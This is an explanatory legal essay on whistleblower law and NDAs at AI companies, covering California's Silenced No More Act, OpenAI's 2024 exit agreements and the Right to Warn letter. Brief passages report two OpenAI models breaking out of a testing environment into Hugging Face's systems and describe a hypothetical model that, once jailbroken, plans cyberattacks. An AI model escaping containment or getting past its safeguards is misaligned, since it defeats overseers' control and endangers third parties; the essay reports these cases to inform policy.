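# Why laws against silencing reports of illegal conduct leave out legal but dangerous AI practices

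## What is a legal but dangerous AI practice, and what keeps an employee from revealing it?

AI companies, like most US technology companies, have employees sign contracts that keep company information secret. California's Silenced No More Act and other US laws modeled on it limit these contracts when they would hide illegal conduct. These laws generally don't cover legal but dangerous practices, meaning conduct that breaks no identifiable law but that an informed employee reasonably thinks could seriously harm people.

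The word "identifiable" matters because the legality of new conduct is often unclear until someone goes to court over it. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that its new model, after some jailbreaking (prompting that gets around a model's safeguards), will plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model anyway and misrepresents the test results in public. After a disaster, a prosecutor might be able to convict the company, since some US criminal laws are very broad, but Bullock and Arnold think it highly uncertain whether the company has broken the law. The employee has to decide whether to speak before any disaster happens and before any prosecutor has tested that question.

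### NDAs, nondisparagement clauses and carve-outs

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract term that forbids a person to reveal specified or broadly defined confidential information. A nondisparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even when the criticism is true and reveals nothing confidential. Federal law has its own definitions of both, in *42 U.S.C. § 19402*. Under these definitions, a nondisclosure clause can cover "conduct" as well as information, and a nondisparagement clause bars any "negative statement" about the other party related to their contract or legal dispute. Neither definition makes an exception for true statements or for statements about dangerous conduct.

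Together, an NDA and a nondisparagement clause leave an employee able to say very little. An NDA alone would let a departing researcher say they had lost confidence in the company's safety work, but not reveal the test results behind that judgment. A nondisparagement clause would bar them from saying even that. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements, which put departing employees' vested equity (shares or similar units they had already earned) at stake, would have barred them from criticizing the company even based on publicly known facts.

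US law starts from freedom of contract. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that mentally competent adults may usually sign away whatever rights they choose unless the contract would violate an important public policy. Courts sometimes refuse on that ground to enforce an NDA against a genuine whistleblower, but employees can't count on this in advance, and the prospect of a lawsuit deters people anyway.

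An unlawful-conduct carve-out is a rule or contract sentence that exempts information about illegal acts from an NDA or nondisparagement clause. The NDA still covers all other confidential information, and the nondisparagement clause still covers all other criticism. An employee can therefore owe silence about legal safety risks even if the contract never mentions them.

The federal *Speak Out Act* (2022) is a narrow example, limited to sexual harassment and sexual assault disputes. It stops courts from enforcing an NDA or nondisparagement clause signed before such a dispute arose. National Law Review's *New Speak Out Act Voids Predispute Nondisclosure and Nondisparagement Provisions* quotes the Act's condition that "conduct is alleged to have violated Federal, Tribal, or State law." If an engineer signs an NDA on the first day at an AI company and a manager later harasses the engineer, courts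 cannot enforce the NDA against the engineer for describing the harassment. If the engineer instead comes to think that the company's new model is unsafe, the Act does not apply. Even if Congress extended it to every subject, it still would not protect the engineer, who would have no violation of law to allege.

There is a decent reason to protect only reports of illegal conduct. Whistleblower law interferes with freedom of contract, and according to LawAI, the public's interest in enforcing its laws justifies that interference. An employee who reports a crime plainly serves that interest. If the practice is legal, the justification has to come from something else, most naturally public safety. Someone then has to decide how much danger is enough, whereas an employer and employee can at least both look up a statute.

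### Void terms, retaliation and lawsuits over secrets

An employee's disclosure raises three legal questions that people often confuse: whether the contract term forbidding it is void, whether the employer may punish the employee, and whether anyone can sue the employee for revealing secrets. Different bodies of law govern these questions, so the employee can win on one and lose on another.

If an NDA is void, the company can't win a lawsuit for breach of it, which especially helps people who have already left. But the company may still fire a current employee for speaking, unless another law forbids it, because most US employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason.

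*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing. Whether a report counts as a protected disclosure depends on its content, its recipient and what the reporter believes. Many statutes require only a reasonable belief, meaning that a sensible person with the same facts could believe the report, even if it proves wrong. LawAI notes that no general federal statute protects private-sector employees in this way. Congress has passed separate laws for railroads, food companies and other industries, and state laws cover some of the gaps. An anti-retaliation law doesn't necessarily override a contract, so a company can weaken the law's protection with a broad NDA unless the statute also makes such agreements unenforceable.

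Even when a law covers an employee's report, the employee may struggle to prove that the report led to the punishment. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks after the executive objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee. The executive denies the discrimination, and outsiders have no way to determine why the company fired the executive.

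Trade secret law can also keep an employee from revealing a practice. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. State and federal statutes, as well as any contract, create liability for revealing one, so an employee can be liable even without an enforceable NDA, and the liability can be criminal. Since 2016, federal law has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or an attorney, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

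Unlawful-conduct carve-outs, the trade-secret immunity, and the main anti-retaliation statute in California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters, all depend on a violation of law. An employee with evidence of a crime therefore has a fair chance of protection under all three, but one with evidence of a lawful danger may have none. A few states and some of the industry statutes also protect reports of danger, but nobody designed those protections with AI in mind.

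### Test cases A, B and C

In case A, an employee has seen signs that make them think a model's testing environment is too weak to contain it. Developers use these isolated computer systems to test a model's riskier abilities, such as hacking. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two models it was evaluating had broken out of such an environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kahn and Forlini, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, 2026).

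Sayidali and colleagues ask what would have happened if an employee had foreseen the model entering another company's computers and told a government body. They find it unclear whether any law would have protected the employee. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger," meaning a serious, identifiable hazard, even when no law has been broken, but it applies only to government employees. An early report would also have given investigators less to work with. After the model entered the computers, they had an incident to examine, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Before that, the employee could have reported only a concern about weak barriers around the model, and it is hard to name a general US law that weak barriers would violate.

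In case B, an employee thinks that a lawful chatbot feature endangers minors. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a law on October 28, 2026, that prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" when a companion chatbot interacts with a child under 18. The law takes effect on January 1. An employee who reports one of those features in December may be describing lawful conduct, while the same report in January would describe a violation, at least for children in New York.

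Other states have different lists, or none. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states this year and describes the resulting rules as increasingly fragmented. Older, general laws may also apply. In October eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children in violation of state consumer protection law. If they win, some of what looked like case B will have been illegal all along, though no employee could have known it at the time.

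In case C, an employee knows that the company is not keeping a public safety promise. The case is modeled on a pledge OpenAI made in July 2023, when it announced a new team, Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Compute means computing power, the main scarce input to AI research. In the same announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI warned that superintelligent AI could lead to human extinction and that nobody yet knew how to steer it.

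OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it had never received anything close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both.

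On this evidence, OpenAI probably broke its promise in the ordinary sense, but that is hard to establish. One source told Kahn that the company had never settled how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with the bulk at the end. OpenAI had also written that it expected "many teams to contribute", so a defender of the company could count computing that Superalignment never received. The pledge was also voluntary. A company that drops a voluntary research budget breaks no AI safety rule, although it may have misled investors or customers, which other laws forbid under their own conditions.

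Case C applies not only to research budgets but to any safety procedure that a company adopts for itself and then skips. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin argues that the law should protect employees who report such lapses, such as the staff who told the press about OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni.

### Why AI has so many such cases

Every industry has some legal dangers, but AI has more than most, partly because it has so few binding technical rules. Many developers have published safety frameworks, but these are voluntary, and only a few jurisdictions have begun to write risk management into law, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, a summary of an international scientific assessment. Law also tends to lag behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold give the example of Napster,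 a file-sharing service that launched in 1999, when no one was sure whether it was legal. By the time courts had dealt with it, successors with slightly different designs had appeared, and lower courts found those lawful until the Supreme Court intervened in 2005. AI developers now release new models several times a year.

The risks are also matters of probability. Someone who reports fraud can often point to a false entry in the books. The employee in case A has only an estimate, perhaps a one-in-twenty chance that the model gets out, and if it doesn't, the warning will look mistaken even though the estimate was sound. A reasonable-belief standard suits this situation fairly well because it depends on what the employee knew at the time. A requirement of "substantial and specific danger" may suit it less well. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a study of how a government-led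 project to build highly capable AI might work, warns that such a danger could be difficult to prove when the nature and timing of AI risks are so hard to determine in advance and experts disagree so much about them. It cites a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

Sayidali and colleagues worry less about the phrase, since courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe before an employee may speak. The word "specific" is probably a bigger obstacle than "substantial." A named chatbot feature that harms teenagers is specific enough, and a particular flaw in a particular test system should be too. A general fear that the next generation of models will escape human control may well be too vague.

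In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies know a great deal that the public does not about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to tell governments any of it. Confidentiality agreements kept the signatories from raising concerns with anyone except the companies themselves. They added, "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity." Some reporting duties have come into force since then, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still found that policymakers had limited access to information about how developers test for and monitor emerging risks.

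Employees in other industries also see things that formal checks miss. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites an estimate that whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Because fraud is illegal by definition, these figures don't directly show how lawful dangers come to light. People probably report those dangers less often, since they have less protection when they do.

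The Hugging Face incident fits the pattern. Weeks before the breach, an internal team at OpenAI had noticed AI agents getting onto the internet when they were not supposed to, and on-call staff did not stop the evaluation after a later alert from a monitoring tool. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the public learned of these warnings only in late August, from OpenAI's technical report.

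## What does California's Silenced No More Act protect, and where does it stop?

California's Silenced No More Act, Senate Bill 331 (SB 331), took effect on January 1, 2022. It lets employees speak to anyone, including reporters, even if a contract forbids it, but only about "unlawful acts in the workplace." An employee at an AI company who has a safety concern may not be protected, either because the practice is legal or because it doesn't count as an act "in the workplace."

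The bill, the California Legislature's *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), amends two statutes. Section 12964.5 of the Government Code governs agreements employees sign when they join, work at or leave a company. Section 1001 of the Code of Civil Procedure governs settlements of claims they have already filed. The bill extended two laws that the legislature passed in 2018 in response to the #MeToo movement, one limited to sex-based claims and the other to current employees. The California Government Code's *California § 12964.5* still has the 2021 text.

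### Which agreements the Act covers

An employer may not make a job, raise or bonus depend on signing away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The rule applies to a nondisparagement agreement "or other document," so it covers NDAs too. A separation agreement may not prohibit these disclosures either, however much the company pays. The employer must also tell departing employees that they have a right to consult an attorney and give them at least five business days to do so. Employees may sign sooner, but the employer can't pressure them by threatening to withdraw the offer or by offering better terms for signing early.

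Section 1001 covers fewer subjects. Once an employee has filed a lawsuit or an agency complaint about sexual assault, harassment, discrimination or related retaliation, a settlement can't stop them from revealing the facts behind the claim. The parties can keep the amount secret, and the claimant can usually ask to keep their identity secret. If the lawsuit is about a dangerous product, section 1001 doesn't restrict the settlement, even if the product was illegal.

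The two sections also leave a gap. Section 12964.5 exempts negotiated settlements of harassment and discrimination claims, including complaints made only through the company's internal process, while section 1001 applies only if the employee has filed a lawsuit or an agency complaint. In *Settlement and nondisparagement agreements* (2021), an analysis from early in the bill's passage, California Senate Judiciary Committee staff acknowledged that a dispute resolved before any formal filing could still end in an NDA.

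### What employees may disclose

The Act defines "information about unlawful acts in the workplace" to include information about harassment, discrimination, and anything else the employee has "reasonable cause to believe is unlawful." This is much broader than the federal Speak Out Act, which covers only sexual harassment and sexual assault. The definition also includes the words "but is not limited to," and a lawyer might argue that they extend it to lawful dangers. That argument would probably fail, because the term being defined is itself about unlawful acts.

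The Act does not limit whom people can tell. The committee expected that some former employees would take their allegations to newspapers or social media. By contrast, whistleblower laws such as section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code mainly protect reports to government bodies or to people inside the company who can act on them. But section 12964.5 does not prohibit firing someone for speaking, so a current employee also needs the protection of an anti-retaliation law.

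The Act requires any term that restricts what employees can disclose about "conditions in the workplace" to include an exception for unlawful conduct. Employers must use the legislature's wording, at least in substance. It tells employees that the agreement leaves them free to talk about unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and "any other conduct that you have reason to believe is unlawful."

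A case from before the Act shows why the required sentence is useful. Marcie Hamilton, a former manager at the e-cigarette company Juul, challenged an NDA that covered any information that could harm the company if disclosed, with no exception for illegal conduct. In September 2020 the federal judge Edward Chen, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, declined to find the NDA unlawful on its face. When a contract term is ambiguous, California courts choose the reading that makes it lawful, so Chen read the NDA as not covering legally protected whistleblowing. He acknowledged some merit in the argument that broad terms deter people anyway. Employees who read only their contract cannot know about an unwritten exception, but since 2022 employers have had to put it in writing.

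An employer that leaves out the required sentence may lose the whole clause. The California Civil Rights Department's *Employment, Separation, and Settlement Agreements* (2022), a guide to the law, gives the example of a clause that bars any statement that would cause the company "harm or embarrassment." The department considers such a clause unlawful and unenforceable, and does not suggest that a company could still use it against criticism of lawful conduct. If courts agree, an AI employee under such a clause would be free to criticize a legal but dangerous practice. But that freedom would exist only because the clause was badly drafted, and the company could end it for future employees by adding the required sentence. A separate, properly drafted NDA would still bind the employee.

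### Trade secrets and remedies

The last subsection of section 12964.5 lets employers protect trade secrets, proprietary information and "confidential information that does not involve unlawful acts in the workplace." The grammar leaves it unclear whether the exception for unlawful acts covers all three or only confidential information. If it covers only confidential information, a company could enforce secrecy about a trade secret that reveals a crime. The committee's staff seem to have assumed that it covers trade secrets too, joking that an employer could protect its trade secrets unless, perhaps, one was a plan to rob a bank.

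Under either reading, the Act leaves a company's NDA in place for lawful dangers. Safety test results, system designs and computing budgets are ordinary confidential business information, and an NDA can still cover them if they involve no unlawful act.

A term that violates the Act is unenforceable. Including one is also an unlawful employment practice, and employees can complain to the Civil Rights Department about it. According to the committee, business groups that opposed the bill warned that workers could also sue and potentially win civil penalties, punitive damages and attorney's fees.

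### Why a belief in danger is not enough

The reasonable-cause standard can protect mistaken reports. Suppose an engineer reports that colleagues have falsified a safety record that the law requires, but was looking at an outdated copy. If a sensible person would have drawn the same conclusion, the Act should still protect the report. It may also protect reports that are mistaken about the law. The committee wanted employees to be able to describe conduct that looks like harassment, even if a court later decided it wasn't severe enough to be illegal.

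The bill originally protected information about "potentially unlawful" acts. Opponents objected, and committee staff agreed that "pretty much any conduct" fit that phrase. The bill's author then proposed the reasonable-cause wording. The original phrase would have been much more useful to AI employees, who often can say only that a practice might turn out to be illegal.

Under the final wording, the employee needs some reason to think that a law forbids the conduct. Being right that the conduct is dangerous isn't enough. For example, two researchers might have the same evidence that a model is unsafe to release, but one reasonably and mistakenly believes that a state law forbids the release, while the other has checked and correctly found that no law does. Only the first can rely on the Act, although the second understands the law better. Employees who use their right to consult an attorney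 may even lose protection by learning that the conduct is legal.

Legal uncertainty helps the employee somewhat. When lawyers disagree about whether an old statute applies to a new kind of product, an employee could reasonably believe that it does. But the employee will have to persuade a judge or arbitrator that the belief was reasonable after already speaking out, and may owe the company damages if the argument fails.

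### Does illegal product conduct happen "in the workplace"?

Even an illegal practice may not count as an act "in the workplace," a phrase the Act doesn't define. The phrase plainly covers a manager who harasses an engineer at the office, but it is less clear whether it covers a company that sells an illegal product or deceives its customers, since the victims are somewhere else.

Several features of Section 12964.5 favor a narrow reading. It belongs to the Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main law against discrimination in jobs and housing. Its only specific examples are harassment and discrimination, and it requires the carve-out sentence only in contract terms that concern workplace conditions. If the legislature had meant to cover every illegal act by an employer, it could have left out the words "in the workplace."

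The committee's staff, however, wrote that a restaurant could make employees promise not to badmouth hamburgers that simply don't taste good, but could not stop them from disclosing that the hamburgers contain spoiled meat in violation of health codes. Spoiled meat endangers customers more than staff, so the committee evidently thought that illegal product conduct could count. The staff were discussing an earlier version of the bill, but it already included the words "in the workplace." Still, courts don't have to follow a committee analysis, and a court could distinguish the example because the cooks handle the meat on the premises.

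The wider reading still seems more persuasive. AI companies make their product decisions at work, and if serving spoiled meat is an act in the workplace, releasing an illegal chatbot feature seems to be one too. But no court or agency appears to have settled the question. The Civil Rights Department's guide paraphrases "in the workplace" as "at work" and does not discuss illegal products or consumer deception. The department also warns that the guide establishes no policy or rights.

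The closest court decision came later in the Juul case, under other statutes. Hamilton and a second former employee added allegations that Juul had coached staff to hide information from regulators and had punished them for internal complaints, some of which were about undisclosed design changes and the rushing of potentially unsafe products to market. In the second ruling, the United States District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (January 2021), Chen let most of the claims proceed, including one under a law that protects disclosures about "working conditions." That phrase is close to "conditions in the workplace," so the ruling slightly supports the wider reading. However, the plaintiffs had alleged violations of law, some of them against Juul's own staff, and Chen had to decide only whether the claims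 were plausible.

A lawsuit against Meta could produce a more direct answer. In June 2026 Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, asked a federal court to declare her 2017 severance agreement unenforceable (Wynn-Williams, *Complaint*, 2026). She argues, among other things, that its nondisparagement clause violates section 12964.5. Her memoir describes sexual harassment, which the Act plainly covers. According to the complaint, she also saw the company target vulnerable young women, for instance by showing teenage girls beauty advertisements right after they deleted selfies. To rule on her full argument, the court would have to decide whether targeting like this happens in the workplace.

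Meta is seeking $50,000 for each alleged breach and, as Fortune (2026) reported, calls the book "divorced from reality." According to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*, Meta also argues that Wynn-Williams agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout. Legal experts cited by KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, think that federal and state labor laws protect the book. Still, the court may never decide the workplace question, because Wynn-Williams signed the agreement about four years before the Act took effect and has offered several other grounds, including duress and Meta's alleged failure to reimburse her expenses.

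### Cases A, B and C under the Act

In case A, where an employee thinks a testing environment is too weak to contain a model, the Act offers almost no protection. Weak barriers violate no obvious law, and their details are the kind of confidential information the Act lets employers protect. The Act might protect the employee if the model later gets into another company's computers, but by then it would be too late to prevent the break-in. Even then, the employee would need reasonable cause to believe that someone had broken a computer-crime law, and such laws usually require intent.

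The employee in case B, who thinks that a chatbot feature endangers minors, has better prospects. The Act doesn't require the violation to be of California law, so an employee in California could probably rely on New York's ban once it takes effect on January 1. Even before then, the lawsuit that eight states filed against OpenAI in October might give the employee reasonable cause to believe that a similar feature already violates consumer protection law. The lawsuit is untested and doesn't prove that the feature is illegal, but most employees would have weaker support. The employee would still need to show that the violation happened in the workplace, probably by comparing the feature to the spoiled meat. If no law plausibly forbids the feature, an NDA can still cover the company's internal data about it, even if the data are alarming.

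In case C, the company has quietly dropped a public safety promise. It may have illegally misled consumers or investors, so this employee may have reasonable cause, unlike the one in case A. The workplace requirement is harder to meet because the company made the misleading statement to outsiders. To show that a team never received its 20% of the company's computing power, the employee would also have to reveal roughly how much the company has and who used it. The company could call those figures confidential. The employee could answer only that they involve an unlawful act in the workplace, which is the point in dispute.

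### Why the legislature chose unlawfulness

The legislature wrote the Act mainly for people who had suffered harassment or discrimination. In the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022), the department's director, Kevin Kish, described the purpose of the #MeToo-era laws as ending "the silencing of victims." California already forbids harassment and discrimination in some detail, so protecting the right to discuss "unlawful" conduct covers most of what the legislature wanted victims to be able to reveal.

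The limit also leaves employers a reason to offer severance pay, which the law doesn't require. Thirteen business and trade organizations warned that the bill would "essentially eliminate the use of severance agreements." The committee replied that companies could still pay for a release of legal claims, protection of their trade secrets, and silence about "perfectly legal matters." If companies could buy none of these, some would probably stop offering severance pay, and workers would lose that money just as they lost their jobs.

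The best argument for limiting protection to reports of illegal conduct is that it lets lawmakers decide what counts as serious wrongdoing. Anyone can call a business decision dangerous, so if the law also protected reports of legal but dangerous conduct, an engineer with a grudge could publish the design of an unreleased product as a safety warning. A judge would have to settle a technical dispute among experts to decide whether the engineer had broken a contract, whereas judges routinely decide whether conduct is illegal. The illegality test also fits into one standard sentence that most employees can understand.

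This argument assumes that lawmakers have already dealt with the danger. The cook can reveal the spoiled meat because a health code forbids serving it. Without the code, the meat would be just as dangerous, but the restaurant could enforce the cook's promise of silence. Most AI employees who worry about a weak testing environment or a rushed release are in the same position, because no law forbids what worries them.

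## How did OpenAI use vested equity to secure silence, and what changed after 2024?

OpenAI, like many startups, pays its staff largely in equity. Until May 2024, it told departing employees they had to sign a secret agreement never to criticize the company or lose the equity they had already earned. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the practice, and a second Vox story five days later drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. By then, California's Silenced No More Act had been in force for more than two years.

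### How the exit agreement worked

Employees held units in a company that OpenAI had set up for their equity. Under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), a quarter of an employee's units normally vested after one year, and the rest vested monthly over the next three. An employee who left had 60 days to sign a general release of claims. If they didn't, the company would cancel all their units, including the vested ones, which tech workers tend to think of as already theirs, like salary they have been paid.

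A general release is a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. It doesn't normally require silence, and the condition in the 2023 agreement doesn't mention criticism. But the release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company," which let OpenAI write the text. Employees saw it only when they left.

OpenAI sent one employee who had resigned a letter that repeated the 60-day condition (OpenAI, 2024). The release itself would lapse after seven days. In return for signing, the employee would keep their vested units and receive nothing else of value.

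The employee waived nearly every legal claim against OpenAI, including claims for retaliation, so anyone the company had punished for raising a safety concern could no longer sue over the punishment. They also promised not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers or its investors "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation." This promise had no time limit and no exception for true statements. A researcher who told a reporter that OpenAI had rushed a safety test would probably have broken it, even if every fact was already public.

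The employee had to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except immediate family, an attorney, an accountant and a tax adviser, and was liable if any of them talked. According to Piper, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Former employees therefore couldn't explain why they were silent, and outsiders couldn't tell whether those employees were satisfied with the company or afraid of it.

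Even after an employee signed, OpenAI could take back the equity if the employee later broke the agreement, and could also claim damages and legal fees.

The employee could still give information to government agencies, discuss sexual harassment, and exercise labor rights that nobody can sign away, such as the right to act together with coworkers over pay and working conditions. None of these exceptions clearly let a former employee warn the public about a dangerous model.

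### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would "behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI systems that are generally smarter than people). He refused to sign the agreement and publicly confirmed that he'd had to give up what would probably have been a huge sum. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that his equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he hadn't signed, he could talk about the agreement, which people who had signed could not safely do.

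Most people signed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week, and a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within the seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received an email warning, "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity." That left little time to find a lawyer and decide whether keeping the right to criticize a former employer was worth millions of dollars.

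The threat worked only on people with vested equity. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online effort to find out which former employees were still bound by nondisparagement agreements, received a reply from someone who had left before any units vested and had never been under one. It also lists several others who reported that they hadn't signed. Those who had stayed longest usually had the most equity to lose, and they probably knew the most about the company.

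### Exclusion from tender offers

One former employee declined to sign the first agreement and sought legal advice. OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel the units and instead warned in new documents that without a signature, "you will not be eligible to participate in future tender events."

A tender offer is a sale that a private company arranges so holders of its equity can cash out. Unlike Google's shareholders, who can sell on the stock market, OpenAI's unit holders could not transfer their units without the company's consent. The 2023 agreement let the holding company's manager, another OpenAI entity, decide when to hold a tender offer, what price to set, and who could take part. Holders also couldn't count on income from the units while they waited. The agreement's first page included a warning that the company might never make a profit and was free to reinvest all its cash.

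Suppose a former researcher has units worth $2 million on paper and wants to criticize OpenAI's safety testing. If OpenAI leaves the researcher out of the next tender offer, the researcher still owns every unit, and OpenAI can truthfully say that it has never clawed back anyone's equity. But the researcher can't use the units to buy a house or pay a lawyer, and loses the money if their value collapses before the next chance to sell. Even if OpenAI never excludes anyone this way, knowing that it could, and that it will choose the sellers again next year, can be enough to keep the researcher quiet.

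Exclusion would also be harder to challenge than cancellation. A former employee whose units were cancelled could at least point to the loss, whereas the agreement gave nobody a right to sell. Courts generally expect a company to use this kind of discretion in good faith, but the employee would have to prove why OpenAI had excluded them.

The 2023 agreement gave the company other powers over former employees. If it decided in good faith that someone's continued membership would be "materially adverse" to its interests, it could remove that person and cancel their units. A company that wanted to punish a prominent critic might well call the critic's membership materially adverse. It could also buy out a former employee at fair market value at any time. Neither power depended on the exit agreement, so the former employees who spoke to Vox had good reason to stay nervous even after OpenAI publicly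 withdrew the threat of cancellation.

### What California law already forbade

OpenAI's release specified California law as its governing law but left out the sentence about unlawful acts that section 12964.5 of the California Government Code requires. The release's exceptions for sexual harassment and reports to agencies gave some of the same protection, but no exception plainly applied to an employee who wanted to tell a reporter about racial discrimination or fraud.

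OpenAI could have pointed to a phrase in the release preserving "protected rights" that cannot be waived. That phrase is a poor substitute for the required sentence, because few people know which of their rights they can waive. Vox published three versions of the exit documents, so other employees may have signed somewhat different terms.

The seven-day deadline is harder to fault. The Act requires a reasonable period of at least five business days, and a week contains five unless one is a holiday. An employee could still argue that a week wasn't reasonable for documents this complicated.

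If courts agree with the California Civil Rights Department, the missing sentence may have made the whole nondisparagement clause unenforceable. In that case, many former OpenAI employees were free to criticize even the company's lawful conduct but didn't know it. To find out, one of them would have had to speak publicly and then win in private arbitration, where the loser would normally pay both sides' legal fees.

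The Act gave less protection to someone who refused to sign. It expressly allows general releases in separation agreements, so OpenAI could probably still have required departing employees to sign a lawful release to keep their units. California also forbids employers from demanding a release in exchange for wages already earned, but it is unclear whether units like these count as wages.

Ordinary contract law gave employees another argument. In *Call for attorneys for OpenAI employees and ex-employees*, a lawyer not licensed in California argued that the agreement was completely unenforceable, with two caveats, because a company can't add new terms to a contract without promising something new in return. The lawyer had not seen the documents, but they partly support the argument, because OpenAI offered only units the employee had already earned. OpenAI could have answered that the units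 had always depended on a release acceptable to the company. An employee's best reply is probably that agreeing to release claims does not mean agreeing to lifelong silence.

OpenAI could easily have complied with the Act by adding the required sentence and still threatened the same equity over safety concerns. Kokotajlo expressed doubts about how OpenAI would behave in the future. Jan Leike, the former co-leader of the Superalignment team, said after resigning in May 2024 that he worried OpenAI had shifted away from a safety-focused culture. Neither alleged an illegal act, so a nondisparagement clause with the California carve-out would still have covered their criticism.

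### OpenAI's explanation and reversal

The day after Piper's story, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized. He wrote that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any document. He said of the practice, "i did not know this was happening and i should have." Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told employees that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

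The documents make these accounts hard to believe. Altman signed the 2023 agreement, with its 60-day condition, in three places, though a busy executive may have missed what was on page 51 of a long legal agreement. It is harder to see how Kwon could have missed the requirement in the short exit letter he signed, which said in one sentence that employees had to sign a release to keep their units. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statements contradicted the documents he had signed.

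In April 2025 Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a court declaration that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew, as Fortune (2025) reported. By then Markov worked at Anthropic, a competitor. Former employees filed the declaration with a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Markov's statement is evidence about what Altman knew, but it doesn't settle the question.

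On May 22, OpenAI went further than Altman's apology and said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure paperwork. It also said it would release former employees from existing clauses, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements* quotes from the memo that OpenAI sent to former staff. The memo covered people whether or not they had signed, so Kokotajlo could keep his units after all.

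Some observers doubted that everyone would receive the memo. Anyone OpenAI left out would still be bound by the secrecy clause and could not safely complain. But several former employees publicly confirmed their release, including Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. There is no good evidence that OpenAI deliberately skipped its critics.

The release is also probably binding. California law lets someone release another person from an obligation in writing without getting anything in return, so OpenAI would struggle to revive a clause it had waived by letter. The memo dropped the ban on criticism and any non-solicitation terms, such as a promise not to recruit OpenAI's staff. The confidentiality agreement that employees had signed on their first day stayed in force, including for Kokotajlo. Former employees can now say that OpenAI's safety testing was rushed,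 but they may still be unable to publish the test results that would prove it.

OpenAI at first told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell in tender offers at the same price "regardless of where they work" and that it didn't expect this to change. This covered people who joined a competitor but did not address those who refused to sign or who criticized the company. In June 2024 CNBC reported that OpenAI would let current and former employees participate in tender offers on the same terms. This was an improvement, but it was a change of policy, and the 2023 agreement had left the choice of sellers to the company.

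### The Right to Warn letter

Kokotajlo was one of 13 signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 4, 2024. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to Time, and the other two were current or former Google DeepMind employees. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, while the one who still worked at Google DeepMind signed by name. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

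The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles. A company would:

- not forbid criticism over risks, or punish it by "hindering any vested economic benefit";
- give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization;
- let them raise such concerns publicly too, as long as trade secrets stay protected;
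- not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

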